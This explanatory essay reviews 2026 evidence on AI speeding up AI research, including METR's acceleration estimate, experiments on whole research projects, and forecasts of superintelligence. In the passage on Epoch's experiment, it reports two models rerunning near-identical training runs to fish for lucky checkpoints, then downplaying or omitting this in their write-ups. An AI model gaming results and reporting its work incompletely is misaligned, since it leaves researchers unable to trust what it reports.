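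METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

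The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone produced a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

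Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers.

Anthropic's public estimate had been lower. In an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

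METR's finding supports Leike's January statement that recursive self-improvement had begun, since AI appears to be speeding up the work that produces better AI. But doubling the pace of progress falls far short of a fast takeoff. Six years of progress would still take three years, and fitting it into six months would require a twelvefold speed-up.

### Whether AI could do a whole project

AI did much worse when researchers gave it an entire research project. Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

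GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after Epoch accounted for how much the model's method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

Both models also repeated near-identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out. This is a problem for Leike's plan whatever the scores, because people had to check every result, which limits how much time automation can save.

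In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two human-written papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original authors graded one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

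One question was about how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. This is close to alignment research, and two of the human paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, so the experiment was a fairly direct test of an automated alignment researcher.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical problems they met, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. Their judgement was much weaker. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

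Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

Stronger models have come out since, and Epoch has tested some of them on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average in October. None of the six models in a later round, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

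These failures are compatible with METR's finding because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a score shows whether a change has helped. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from incremental work of this sort. If so, AI could greatly speed up the development of more capable models while still having poor research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research.

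Alignment research may benefit less from automation than capabilities research, because Leike's team made little progress in 2025 on tasks that have no clear right answer. In 2023 he expected alignment research to gain on capabilities research if automation helped both equally. The 2026 results suggest that automation helps most where progress is easy to score, which probably favours capabilities research for now.

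AI's judgement may be improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked models what they would have done next. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic chose only moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Another Claude model also did the grading. The improvement over five months is more informative than either percentage.

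Leike had defined the automated alignment researcher as about as good as human experts, and the models in these tests were not. The work could arguably still be called "mostly finished", since the engineering half of the job does seem to be mostly automated. But a researcher who can't tell when an approach has failed is missing a central part of the job. Leike had said in 2023 that the project would take longer if the capabilities his schedule assumed were delayed, and they had not fully arrived by mid-2026.

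### The solution due by mid-2027

The last year of the schedule was for using the automated researcher to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. With about ten months of that year left, Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, said that the company had no plan yet.

OpenAI's 2023 definition of success also required convincing other researchers. If a senior alignment researcher at Leike's company thinks the company has no plan yet, other researchers are unlikely to be convinced by July 2027.

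Hubinger also put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, as the journalist Yashar Ali (2026) reported. This figure combines the chance that AI becomes powerful enough with the chance that it then kills everyone, so it isn't a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. But it implies that he sees at least a 10% chance of AI that dangerous by 2036.

The goal might be only a year or two late. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might have almost fully automated it by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If a capable automated alignment researcher arrived at the end of 2027 and needed the year Leike had allowed, the solution would come at the end of 2028.

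That projection depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches 99% in early 2028, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points reaches it around June 2027. Both dates could be too early if the last tasks to automate are the hardest, as the experiments on whole projects suggest. Even at 99%, Claude would be leading the work under supervision, so people might still spend a lot of time on it.

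### Superintelligence this decade

If the decade ends with 2029, just over three years remain for superintelligence to arrive this decade. Several people close to the leading companies expect major steps towards it much sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. He also wrote that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if exponential progress continued, which he said was not certain.

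The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. A scenario is one detailed story about the future, so its date is a weaker claim than a forecast. But Mowshowitz judged that the speed-up METR found was several months ahead of the scenario's, and wrote that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

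AI researchers as a whole have given much later dates. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 of them, described in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

These forecasts are about different things. In 2023 Leike and Sutskever meant AI vastly smarter than humans, which is a stricter standard than Amodei's "better than humans at essentially everything". The survey question differs from both because "every job" includes physical work and the AI must also be cheaper than human workers. If robots remain expensive, superintelligence could therefore arrive well before the survey's condition is met. An AI that builds its successor might arrive before either, and how soon superintelligence followed would depend on the speed of takeoff.

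The survey's respondents have already proved too cautious on one point. They estimated a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to download and fine-tune an open language model on its own. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were routinely fine-tuning such models in mid-2026.

Projections for 2029 differ widely depending on which trend continues. Anthropic reported that the length of task AI can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do software tasks that take a person 12 hours. If that length doubled every four months from March 2026, AI could complete tasks of about 29,000 hours by the end of 2029, or nearly 15 years of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, the figure would be about 1,000 hours, or six months of work. Neither would amount to superintelligence,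 since people can do these tasks.

It is also becoming harder to tell which trend AI is following. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to test the model on. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

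Sceptics start from this gap between tests and real work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article accompanying the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, points out that claims of imminent recursive self-improvement rest largely on tasks where success is easy to verify. Deciding which questions matter, or when to abandon an approach, is harder to score and therefore harder to train. If AI doesn't learn to make these decisions, the pace of research will continue to depend on people.

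Anthropic considers this possible, though unlikely, and adds that shortages of chips or energy could also slow progress. It argues that automation would still speed up research a great deal if people only had to set direction, which is a small part of the work. That is true, but the time people spent setting direction would limit the gain.

The sceptics have strong evidence about 2026 models but much less about 2029 models. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job in February 2026. AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade, according to Hong and colleagues. Owen and Bye likewise described AI as far from automating its own research, but called recent progress "exceptionally fast".

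Leike and Sutskever wrote only that superintelligence could arrive this decade. Rejecting that claim would mean arguing that poor judgement, or a shortage of chips or energy, will almost certainly hold AI back for another three years. The failures in the 2026 experiments are not strong enough evidence for that.
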